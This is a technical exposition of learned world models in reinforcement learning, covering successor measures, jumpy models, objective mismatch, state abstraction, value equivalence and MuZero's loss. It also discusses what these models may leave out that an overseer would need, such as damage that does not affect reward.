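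$$m^\pi_\gamma(X \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s' \in X] + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, m^\pi_\gamma(X \mid s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[s' \in X]$ is 1 if the next state $s'$ lies in $X$ and 0 otherwise. The term with weight $1-\gamma$ is the ordinary one-step transition, which doesn't involve the policy. The rest depends on $\pi$, and at a discount of 0.99 it has 99% of the weight. With a one-step model we could replace $\pi$ after training, but this network has learned the transitions and the policy together, so we can't replace one without the other.

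A *geometric horizon model*, named for the geometric distribution of the stopping times, is a generative network that samples from the successor measure. Training follows the Bellman equation and needs only single transitions from a log. With probability $1-\gamma$, the target is the next state in the log. Otherwise, the target is a sample from the model itself, started from that next state with the action that the policy $\pi$ would take there. The log may therefore come from a different policy. But if the log has no example of $\pi$'s action in that state, the target is a guess, so the coverage problem of one-step models remains.

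The model feeds its predictions back to itself throughout training, though not when someone uses it. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier geometric horizon models struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps for this reason. Its method builds on *flow matching*, which trains a network to move random noise gradually towards a realistic sample. The network learns from finished samples and also learns to match the movements of an older copy of itself partway along the path. This makes the training signal less noisy, and the paper proves that an idealised version of the method converges to the correct successor measure.

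The method extended accurate predictions to more than five times the previous horizon. It learned from 10 million transitions collected by an exploring policy, but made predictions about other policies, each trained for a particular task. At an average horizon of 100 steps on a simulated walking robot, the value estimates from its predictions had a mean squared error of 28, compared with 2,458 and 3,691 for two older types of generative model.

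*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) generalises the approach from geometric stopping times to any distribution of horizons. It notes that the model extrapolates beyond its training data when data is scarce, and that accurate predictions at longer horizons may require more expressive networks. Both limits seem likely to apply to the whole approach.

A model tied to one policy can still help to train another. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trained a geometric horizon model on the combined behaviour of all the unknown policies that had collected a dataset. If one policy had gone from A to B in a maze and another from B to C, the model could start at A and produce C, even though no single log contained that trip. They then used such states as goals for a new policy while it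 learned to imitate the logged actions. Average success rose from 31% to 79% in simple navigation tasks, from 29% to 56% in tasks with image input, and from 13% to 52% in object manipulation. But the model does not simulate the new policy's own behaviour. It only supplies a wider choice of goals, all reachable by some combination of the logged behaviours.

### Conditioning on a family of policies

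A model can cover more than one policy by taking a code for the policy as an extra input. Farebrother and colleagues trained such a version of their 2025 model and used it to choose among 256 policies at every step, which improved performance by roughly 30% over the original policy for each task. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) adds the discount as an input, so a planner can also choose how far to look ahead. This *jumpy world model* takes a state, an action, a policy code and a discount, and returns a sample of a later state. In the experiments, the code was a goal, so each policy amounts to heading for a particular place.

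Long horizons are the hardest to learn, because almost the whole training target comes from the model's own predictions. A *consistency loss* eases this by building long predictions out of shorter ones. For a short-horizon discount $\beta$ and a long-horizon discount $\gamma$, it relies on the relation

$$m_\gamma = w_1\, p + w_2\, m'_\beta + w_3\, m^+_\gamma$$

where $p$ is the one-step transition, $m'_\beta$ is the short-horizon prediction from the next state, and $m^+_\gamma$ is the long-horizon prediction from a state sampled from $m'_\beta$. The weights are $w_1 = 1-\gamma$, $w_2 = \gamma(1-\gamma)/(1-\beta)$ and $w_3 = \gamma(\gamma-\beta)/(1-\beta)$. For horizons of 50 and 200 steps, they are about 0.5%, 25% and 75%. Most of the long-horizon prediction thus starts from a point about 50 steps ahead instead of one step ahead.

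In the largest maze, the loss reduced the distance between predicted and real states by 28% for one type of policy, and fewer predicted states lay beyond walls the robot could not have crossed. Planning success improved by only about 5% on average, because the planner mostly used horizons of 50 to 100 steps, where the model was already accurate enough.

The planner chains policies. It draws a few hundred sequences of goals from the model. For each sequence, it samples a state the agent might reach under the policy for the first goal, then a state it might reach from there under the policy for the next goal, and so on. A weighted sum of the rewards in these states estimates the plan's value. The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. A typical maze plan chained five policies with horizons of 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 steps. The model still received its own predictions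 as input, but a plan covering about 500 steps needed five predictions instead of 500.

The tests used a simulated four-legged robot in mazes of three sizes and a robot arm that had to move one to four cubes. On the long tasks, chaining policies increased the success rate by 201% on average, or about threefold, compared with planning single actions with a one-step model. Compared with choosing one policy for the rest of the task, it increased the success rate by 89%. The one-step model had the same architecture and training procedure as the multi-step model, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled.

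The rates below compare each type of policy acting alone with the same type under chained planning. They are absolute rates, because relative gains look large when the starting rate is low. One type of policy imitates the log directly. Another also imitates the log, but uses one network to pick nearby subgoals and a second to reach them. The third learns from rewards.

| Task | Imitation | Two-level imitation | Reward-trained |
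|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 49% → 85% | 94% → 94% | 65% → 65% |
| Large maze | 18% → 73% | 78% → 92% | 23% → 48% |
| Giant maze | 0% → 3% | 42% → 79% | 0% → 1% |
| One cube | 90% → 99% | 80% → 97% | 58% → 91% |
| Two cubes | 15% → 97% | 76% → 77% | 12% → 82% |
| Three cubes | 9% → 92% | 64% → 83% | 12% → 83% |
| Four cubes | 0% → 76% | 24% → 67% | 0% → 57% |

Some policies had little room to improve, such as two-level imitation in the medium maze. In the giant maze, three of the five policy types tested stayed at 3% or below, probably because they were too weak to provide useful pieces for a plan. Planning made some policies worse. On one task in the medium maze, it lowered the reward-trained policy from 90% to 53%, though the 53% comes from only 30 runs.

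Some of the gain comes from the planner choosing the next action rather than from looking further ahead, and this choice matters a great deal for some policies. One policy type, not shown in the table, learns by contrasting goals it reached with random ones. Planning raised its success with three cubes from 1% to 73%, but only to 5% when the planner chose just the goals and left the next action to the policy.

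### What the longer reach costs

A jumpy world model depends more on the policy as its horizon grows. At a discount of 0, it predicts only the next state, so the policy code makes no difference and any policy can use the model. At 0.99, nearly all of the prediction depends on which policy the code specifies. Long-range predictions can differ for another policy even if the log covers every action that policy takes. Farebrother and colleagues used five types of policy, all learned from the same logs. One accurate one-step model could have worked for all five, but they trained a separate jumpy model for each type.

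An overseer therefore has to keep the predictor up to date. If developers retrain an agent, a model of its old policy will go on predicting the old behaviour, and its output will not show that the policy has changed. The overseer also needs access to the new policy to update the model, because most training targets depend on the action the policy would take next.

A successor measure also omits the order of events. It gives the right average for any reward that depends on single states, but not the statistics of whole sequences. Suppose two buildings each have a room with wet paint on the floor and a room with a white carpet, and the model's state records only the robot's position. In the first building, the robot starts in a random room and then alternates between the two. In the second, it picks a room at random and stays there. At every moment the robot is equally likely to be in either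 room, so the successor measure from the starting point is the same in both buildings, but only the alternating robot carries paint onto the carpet. If the state also recorded the paint, the predictions would include the damage, but the overseer might still not learn how it happened.

Brief events are also easy to miss. At a discount of 0.99, a state that the agent is certain to pass through once, at step 50, has a probability of only 0.6% in the successor measure. A batch of 128 samples would miss it nearly half the time. A broken vase stays broken, so it appears in many samples, whereas a near collision with a person may not appear in any.

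M3 keeps the order because it predicts a state for every step, although its separate predictors aren't constrained to agree with one another. A chain of jumpy predictions keeps some of the order, as a few snapshots dozens of steps apart. An overseer can ask for shorter jumps to see more of what happens in between, but each additional jump feeds another prediction back into the model. Jumps of a single step produce an ordinary rollout.

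## Accuracy and abstraction: what a model can leave out

One-step and multi-step models both learn by reducing prediction error, but a more accurate prediction can be less useful for choosing an action, as in the simulated web shop. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem, which arises when engineers train a model to predict accurately but judge it by the reward an agent earns when planning with it.

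Suppose a robot can move a box by pushing it, which succeeds with probability 0.60, or by lifting it, which succeeds with probability 0.55. Model A predicts 0.57 for pushing and 0.58 for lifting. Each prediction is off by only 0.03, but a robot that chooses the action with the higher predicted probability would lift the box, which is the worse choice. With Model B, which predicts 0.90 for pushing and 0.20 for lifting, the robot would correctly choose to push, even though the errors are at least ten times as large.

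Accuracy still limits the loss from a wrong choice. If a model's error is at most $\epsilon$ on every action, it can reverse the order of two actions only when their true probabilities differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the mistake lowers the chance of success by at most $2\epsilon$. For Model A this limit is 0.06, and the actual loss is 0.05. For errors as large as Model B's, the limit is 0.65. Model B's correct choice also depends on which options are available. If the robot could slide the box too, with a true probability of 0.70 that both models predict correctly, it would slide the box using Model A but still push it using Model B. Model B would also mislead an overseer who approves any action with at least an 80% chance of success.

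Trained models show the same mismatch. Lambert and colleagues adjusted the last layer of a Cart Pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to make planning worse without harming the predictions. The agent's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the probability that the model assigned to recorded transitions rose slightly. They also compared 1,000 Cart Pole models. More accurate models tended to lead to more reward when the test data came from expert behaviour, but this trend did not hold on data from across the state space. Giving more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory improved planning when data was scarce, but this requires knowing the best trajectory in advance and ties the model more closely to one policy.

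Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts its own future latent state instead of the next image. They continued training a finished model on a block-pushing task. After one more pass through the data, its one-step error had fallen by 32% and planning success had risen from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four further passes cut the error by another 11% but left success about the same. Across 15 checkpoints, one after each of the five passes in three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a navigation task with two rooms, a 93% reduction in error came with a 0.7 percentage point drop in success.

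The tests could not reliably detect differences below about four to seven points, so they may have missed small gains. But where training data was sparse, success on the block-pushing task started at 80% and also stopped improving after the first pass, so the task had not simply become too easy. Success may have stopped improving because the remaining errors were already too small to change many decisions.

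### Levels of state abstraction

If a planner can tolerate some errors, a model can also leave things out on purpose. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sets out five levels of *state abstraction*, a rule for treating multiple states as one. The levels differ in what the merged states must have in common. Three of them refer to *action values*. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

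The table runs from strict to loose. Its last column follows from the definitions.

| Level | What merged states must share | What the abstraction still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | The reward for each action, and the probability of reaching each other group of merged states | New tasks whose rewards depend only on the distinctions it keeps |
| Values under all policies | $Q^\pi$ for every action and every policy | Comparing policies on the original reward |
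| Optimal action values | $Q^*$ for every action | The original task, including the next-best choice if someone vetoes the best action once |
| Best action and its value | The best action and its $Q^*$ | The original task, with no ranking of the other actions |
| Best action only | The best action | Carrying out a known solution, though replanning may fail |

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman give an example in a small grid world. Each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action raises the counter and always costs 1. Another changes the colour, at a cost that depends on the current colour. Neither action brings any benefit.

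An abstraction that preserves optimal action values can drop the counter but must keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of a bad action. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour as well. If the colour and the counter have ten possible values each, the number of states per position falls from 100 to 10 and then to 1. The loosest abstraction also drops the vertical position. Standard planning then finds a worse policy, because states with the same best action but different values share one estimate.

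The other four levels all guarantee that an optimal plan in the abstract model is optimal in the real environment. But *Q-learning*, which estimates action values from observed rewards, reliably converges to the correct values only at the three strictest levels. At the fourth, which preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the behaviour policy stays fixed, although the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal.

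Even bisimulation would drop the counter, since no reward depends on it. If a later task rewarded a high counter, the abstract model would be useless for it. Bisimulation would also merge the robot's broken vase with an intact one if the difference didn't affect the reward. Walsh and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping every variable that matters in at least one of many sampled tasks. They warn that the abstraction can still drop a variable that a new task needs if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

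Another level is stricter than all five. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) call an abstraction *observation-predictive* if it also retains enough to predict what the agent will observe next. Such an abstraction has to keep an on-screen counter even if the counter doesn't affect reward. They prove that every observation-predictive abstraction meets the conditions for bisimulation, and that every bisimulation preserves optimal action values, but the reverse is not true in either case.

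Exact merging rarely helps with camera images. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that there is nothing to merge when no two situations are exactly alike. Agents therefore learn an approximate abstraction, and the training signal largely determines what the abstraction leaves out.

### Three training signals

Latent world models learn mainly from three signals. The Dreamer agents learn by **reconstruction**, which trains a decoder to reproduce the real image from the latent state. In **self-prediction**, used by JEPA models, the network predicts the latent state it will compute from the next observation. In **reward and value prediction**, the latent state only has to support correct predictions of rewards and returns. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is the best-known example.

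Ni and colleagues match these signals to levels of abstraction. At its optimum, reconstruction combined with reward prediction gives an observation-predictive abstraction. Self-prediction combined with reward prediction gives a bisimulation. MuZero's training preserves rewards and optimal action values, but Ni and colleagues leave open which level of abstraction it reaches.

Self-prediction cannot work alone, because an encoder that maps every situation to the same vector predicts its own future perfectly. Learning values at the same time can prevent this. Ni and colleagues show that the reward is then implicit in the model, even if no part of the network predicts it:

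$$R(z,a) = Q^*(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(z',a')\big]$$

Here $z$ is the latent state and $z'$ is the next one. In the robot's hall, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the first move, which is the correct reward.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) compared what the latent state retains when a model is trained with reconstruction or with self-prediction. The agent received 12-by-12-pixel images in which a small patch switched on and off at random, and it earned a reward if its action matched the patch. After training, a simple classifier predicted whether the patch was on from the latent state. Its accuracy was 100% with reconstruction and 51% with self-prediction, which is close to guessing. Enlarging the latent state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the 51% only to 56%. The latent state had room for the patch, but self-prediction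 did not train the model to encode something unpredictable.

Adding reward prediction brought accuracy back to 100%, and reward labels on only 2% of the transitions gave 77%. When the patch had no effect on reward, the reward-trained model dropped it, while the reconstruction-trained model kept it. Pendharkar built these tiny environments to show that the failure exists, so the results don't indicate how often it occurs in practice.

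In comparisons on harder tasks, no approach wins consistently. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) compared variants of Dreamer in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements.

| Training signal | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Self-prediction and reward | 16.2% |
| Reconstruction and reward (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Self-prediction, with the reward signal cut off from the model | 12.7% |
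| Action and value prediction (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| Neither reconstruction nor self-prediction | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two scores could be due to chance, and DreamerV3 collected more reward in total. The last model still learned to predict rewards, so reward prediction alone was a poor training signal here. Hauri and Zenke suggest that MuDreamer did badly because actions carry little information in Crafter. MuDreamer had performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari games and simulated robots, and better when the robots appeared against natural backgrounds.

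Reconstruction has the most trouble with distracting detail. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) replaced the decoder with a loss that matches the latent state to a compact encoding of the image. Their agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on 70 standard control and manipulation tasks and trained 1.59 times as fast. It gained most on tasks with very small objects. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared predicting latent states with predicting observations, using the same type of network for both. Latent prediction held up better as observation noise increased, especially on tasks that needed 25 planning steps. But *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) added latent prediction to reconstruction-based models to make the comparison fairer, and did not conclude that reconstruction is generally worse.

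Value-based training has a further weakness when the model is random. Its loss compares the value of one predicted next state with the value of the real one. Suppose the real next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that samples both outcomes with equal probability has an average squared error of 0.5, but a model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so training favours the model that is wrongly certain. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result and correct the loss by subtracting the model's own variance. Even with good value losses, they had to add self-prediction to get meaningful performance on simulated humanoids.

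A model that predicts a single outcome with false certainty may do little harm to a planner that only needs the average value. But an overseer would see one mediocre outcome when the real environment has an even chance of a bad one.

### Prediction error, uncertainty and collisions

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a workshop study from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined objective mismatch in a task where mistakes cause collisions. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It received 32 noisy distance measurements of its surroundings, its own speed and the direction of the goal. A collision ended the episode.

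Wang trained four types of world model on the same 200 episodes and gave them all the same planner, which compared 50 candidate action sequences of ten steps each. The table shows the results over 200 test episodes per model.

| World model | Error after ten steps | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
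| Physics formula with learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Fully learned model | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The abstract describes planning as statistically equivalent across all four models, but this holds only for the three single models. The ensemble had the second-lowest error and by far the worst results. "Equivalent" also means a difference of less than one reward unit, which is a fairly generous margin when typical rewards lie between −5 and −1. But other tests support the main finding. With 16 times as much training data, the fully learned model's error fell by a factor of 3.4, while its collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%. In a pendulum task with a hidden amount of damping, two models whose errors differed eightfold earned about the same reward.

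Wang's explanation is that many errors affect all candidate plans alike. In the box example, a model that predicted 0.40 for pushing and 0.35 for lifting would be off by 0.20 on both but still rank them correctly. Hidden obstacles or unknown damping can cause such errors. Training a model directly to rank plans did not help. One version learned to predict the same outcome for every action. Another became much less accurate, and its preferred action still differed from the best one 94% of the time.

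The study then tested an uncertainty penalty based on disagreement within an ensemble. The robot collided in 26% of episodes without a penalty, 30% with a small one, and 34% with a larger one. Disagreement had a correlation of only 0.11 with closeness to an obstacle. It was highest in open areas with little training data and low near moving obstacles, whose paths are easy to predict once the robot has detected them. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps.

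Penalties tied directly to collisions worked much better. A small network trained on past collisions reduced the collision rate to 14%, a penalty on predicted time to collision reduced it to 11%, and a penalty on closeness to obstacles reduced it to 1%. The last result is not very surprising, since a collision is a distance close to zero. Many other kinds of harm have no sensor that measures them so directly.

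With 200 episodes per setting, each collision rate is uncertain by about six points in either direction. It is therefore clear that the uncertainty penalty failed to help, but less clear that it did harm. The 26% baseline matches none of the four collision rates in the table, so the two experiments are hard to compare directly. Wang limits the claim to partially observed environments where costs change abruptly. In fully observed environments with smooth dynamics, lower error does go with better planning, and uncertainty penalties work more as expected.

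Uncertainty can still help decide how far to trust a prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* uses it to train policies for real robots from existing data. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* penalises uncertainty and predicted safety costs separately. Wang's results support keeping the two separate, because a model can predict a collision with low uncertainty.

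### What an overseer may need

Zhu notes that a model only has to capture what its purpose requires. A planner and an overseer have different purposes, so a detail that one can safely ignore may be essential to the other. Pendharkar's reward-trained model worked as intended when it dropped features that had no effect on reward. If one of those features had recorded damage to someone's property, no decoder could have recovered that feature from the latent state, and testing the agent's return would not have revealed the loss.

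This is a good reason to prefer a model that keeps more than the reward requires, but keeping everything is hard. A model trained to reconstruct images is scored on every pixel, so an object that fills 1% of the image makes up only about 1% of what the model is scored on. Morihira and colleagues argue that such models use capacity on large backgrounds and can miss small objects that matter. The model could therefore lose a vase at the edge of the picture even though nobody chose to leave it out.

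Even a model that keeps the vase may be hard to read. Cheung and He trained a decoder to translate latent states into physical quantities such as positions. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, prediction added less than 1% of the decoder's error. The rest was already present when the decoder read the latent state of the real next image. A person who saw the decoded cube in the wrong place would probably blame the prediction, even though almost all of the error came from the encoding or the decoder.

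Engineers can also train the model to predict what an overseer cares about. In Pendharkar's experiment, a model trained on direct labels of the patch kept it perfectly, and the result with 2% of reward labels suggests that a few such labels might be enough. Wang's collision network did something similar without changing the world model. Both approaches require someone to name the harm in advance. For harms nobody has named, the overseer depends on whatever else the model happens to retain, which favours a detailed model despite its drawbacks.

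The planner doesn't have to use that detailed model. Wang's planner made 500 one-step predictions for every action, ten for each of 50 candidate plans. Checking only the chosen plan would take ten predictions, so an overseer could use a much slower and more detailed model than the planner, as long as both models describe states and actions in compatible terms.

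## Value-equivalent models: keeping only what affects value

A more accurate model doesn't reliably lead to better plans, so some engineers no longer train the model to predict states. They only require it to be value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues define this condition using the Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of each state's value by looking one step ahead.

Let $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ be the environment's operator for policy $\pi$, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ the same operator with the model's predicted rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to each state, the model is *value equivalent* to the environment if

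$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

If the model's rewards are right, this condition only requires the model to match each function's average value over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and a function assigns 0 to A, 1 to B and 0.5 to a third state, C. A model that always predicts C passes the test for this function, although the action never leads to C. The same model would fail the test for a function that assigns 1 to C and 0 to the other two.

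*VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, uses a value function that rates how good each state is for reaching a given goal. The predicted state only has to be on the same *level set* as the real next state, meaning that the two have the same value. If value depended only on distance to the goal, a robot's predicted position could be anywhere on the circle around the goal that passes through its real next position.

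### How policies and functions narrow the choice

Adding a policy or a function to the test can only reduce the set of models that pass. The true model always passes, and it is the only one that does if the test includes every policy and every function. If the chosen type of network cannot represent the true model, no network of that type passes this full test.

A model that is correct for a few well-chosen policies and functions is also correct for many others. If it gives the right averages for two functions, it also gives the right average for any weighted sum of them. Policies combine in a similar way, and the weights may differ from state to state. In a world with four actions, four policies therefore cover every policy if each always takes a different action. In a world with ten states, ten functions cover every function, as long as none of the ten is a weighted sum of the others.

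Grimm and colleagues also measured how quickly the choice of models narrows. Suppose the rewards are known and the world has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, counting only those that are not combinations of the others, the number of dimensions in which a value-equivalent transition function can still vary is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

Ten states and four actions make 40 state-action pairs. Each pair has ten next-state probabilities that add up to 1, so nine are free, which gives 360 free dimensions before any test is applied.

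| Policies ($m$) | Functions ($k$) | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No test | No test | 360 |
| 4 | 3 | at most 280 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | at most 100 |
| 1 | 10 | at most 300 |

For four policies and three functions, the calculation is 10 × (40 − 12) = 280. This bound is somewhat loose because it leaves out the constraint that probabilities add up to 1. Including that constraint lowers the bound to 240, unless some weighted sum of the three functions is constant. The last two rows show another form of the coverage problem of one-step models. If the test includes too few policies, even a complete set of functions cannot determine what every action does.

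Testing a model only on what affects value helps when the model has limited capacity. The usual training method, *maximum likelihood*, makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible, which spreads the model's capacity over everything in them. Grimm and colleagues prove that the resulting model can fail the value test even when another model of the same size could pass it.

The experiments compared the two approaches on data from an agent acting at random, and limited how complex the transition model could be. In Four Rooms, a grid navigation task, and Catch, where a paddle has to meet a falling ball, value-equivalent training led to better policies at every model capacity and number of functions tested. The advantage was greatest for the most limited models. It also largely held in Cart Pole, where both the model and the value functions were neural networks.

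The choice of functions can tie a model to one agent's design. Suppose an agent computes values as a weighted sum of 20 fixed features of the state. For this agent, a model that gives the right averages for those 20 features is as good as a perfect one. The same model may be worse than a perfect one for a second agent that uses other features, even if both agents pursue the same reward.

Planning several steps ahead means applying the Bellman operator repeatedly, each time to the function produced by the previous application. A model that passes the test for the first function can fail it for the second, so the guarantee covers a whole plan only if every function that arises along the way is in the set or is a weighted sum of functions in it.

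### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this condition by comparing results after several steps. A model is value equivalent of *order k* if $k$ applications of its operator give the same result as $k$ applications of the real one:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

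Every application multiplies the influence of the starting function by the discount. As $k$ grows, that influence vanishes and only the policy's value function remains. In the limit, the test is simply whether each policy has the same value function in the model and in the environment:

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

A model that passes is *proper value equivalent*. Engineers no longer have to choose any functions, only policies.

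This test is much easier to pass. One proof uses an environment whose states form a ring, and a model in which every state leads back to itself. The same method works for the robot's hall. In a model where the robot always stays where it is, it can earn 0.09 per step in the hall, 0.1 per step in either passage and nothing in the delivery room. At a discount of 0.9, a steady reward is worth ten times its amount per step, so the hall is worth 0.9 and each passage 1. These are the real values under every policy, even though the robot never moves in the model.

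Many models can remain even when the test includes every policy, because value functions are only a small part of all possible functions. If some feature of the state never affects value, such as the background of an image, the model can predict anything for it. Grimm and colleagues construct one acceptable model for each setting of the irrelevant features by freezing them at that setting. Ten lamps that could each be on or off without affecting the reward would give 1,024 different models.

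A value-equivalent model can also misrepresent features that affect value. In Four Rooms, a proper value-equivalent model let the agent move diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. The errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the right value.

All of these models nevertheless lead to an optimal policy for the original reward. Each policy has the same value in the model as in reality, so the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. The test only needs to include deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. In experiments with limited model capacity, training on this smaller set of policies led to better plans than training on all policies, because more models satisfy the weaker test.

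Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might underestimate its value. Ten states and four actions already give 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues therefore consider the full test infeasible in practice, and they leave open what happens when a model is only approximately equivalent.

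### A vase that never breaks

A more plausible-looking model of the robot's hall also leaves out damage. Suppose that in the model both "left" and "right" lead to the right passage, the vase is intact in every state, and the rewards are correct. Under any policy, the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the passages are worth 1, and the delivery room is worth 0, all as in reality. The model is therefore proper value equivalent for all policies. A robot that plans with it will deliver on time, and no test of the robot's return will reveal that the model is wrong about the vase.

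The one-step test can reveal the error if it includes the right function. Let $u$ be 1 in states where the vase is intact and 0 where it is broken. For the policy "always left", one application of the operator in the hall gives

$$\mathcal{T}[u] = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal{T}}[u] = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

The real result is 0 and the model's is 0.9, so the model fails. For the policy "always right", both results are 0.9, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the problem.

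The gap between the two results also depends on the number of applications, $k$. If the robot waits in an end state after its delivery, the gap is $0.9^k$, which falls from 0.9 after one application to 0.81 after two and about 0.005 after fifty. Adding $u$ to the proper test as a starting function would therefore have no effect.

To evaluate what happens to the vase over a long horizon, we can define a second reward of 1 for every move that ends with the vase intact. "Always left" is then worth 0 in reality, but 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in the model. A proper test on this second reward would reject the model. Requiring correct values for many different goals similarly narrows the choice of models.

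These definitions allow an overseer's questions to be added to the functions a model has to respect, though neither paper draws this inference. Because of the rule about weighted sums, some questions don't need a function of their own. A model that gives the right probability for "the vase is broken" and for "the door is open" will also give the right expected total penalty for the two. But it may be wrong about how often both happen together, so that question needs its own function. Someone also has to be able to tell from the training data whether the vase broke.

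### MuZero's loss, term by term

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

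The network $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state. The network $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The network $f$ predicts a policy $p$ and a value $v$ from a latent state. To choose a move, the agent runs *Monte Carlo tree search*, which uses these networks to simulate 800 action sequences per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The agent then tends to choose the action that the search explored most often.

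For training, the model starts from a moment $t$ in a recorded game and receives the actions that the agent really took next, five in a row. After each one, the loss compares the model's predictions with the record:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

| Term | What the model predicts | What the loss compares it with |
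|---|---|---|
| Reward, $\ell^r$ | The immediate reward | The reward the agent received |
| Value, $\ell^v$ | The return from here on | In board games, the final result; in Atari, the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest |
| Policy, $\ell^p$ | The probability of each action | How often the search explored each action at that point in the game |
| Weight penalty, $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | Nothing | Zero, which keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small |

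According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), the reward term is zero in board games. Only the final result counts there, and the value term already covers it. The value term is a squared error in board games. In Atari, where scores vary widely, MuZero instead divides the range of possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each.

No loss term compares the predicted latent state with the real next state or image. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the latent state has ["no semantics of environment state attached to it"]. The policy term also makes the model depend on the agent's own behaviour, because the latent state has to contain whatever helps predict which actions the search will select.

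According to Voelcker and colleagues, several later systems add self-prediction, which gives the model something to learn before the agent has found enough reward to estimate values well.

Grimm and colleagues connect this loss to proper value equivalence. They analyse a simplified version with squared errors and no policy term, and assume that the search's value estimates equal the network's own. Under a further assumption about how value errors are spread over states, they prove that

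$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\ell_t] \;\ge\; \big\| v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\|^2$$

where $C$ is a constant and $K$ is the number of steps the model predicts. The right side is zero exactly when the model assigns the correct value function to $\pi$, at least on the states that $\pi$ visits. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the model towards proper value equivalence. In a random environment the loss stays above zero even for a perfect model, so the bound still leaves some room for error.

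The policy $\pi$ in this result is the one that MuZero currently follows, but the guarantee of an optimal plan requires correct values for every deterministic policy. The 2020 paper offered a more generous reading, in which the varied action sequences in training stand in for many policies, and suggested that this might explain why MuZero outperforms similar systems. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) investigates empirically what trained MuZero models predict correctly for policies other than their own.

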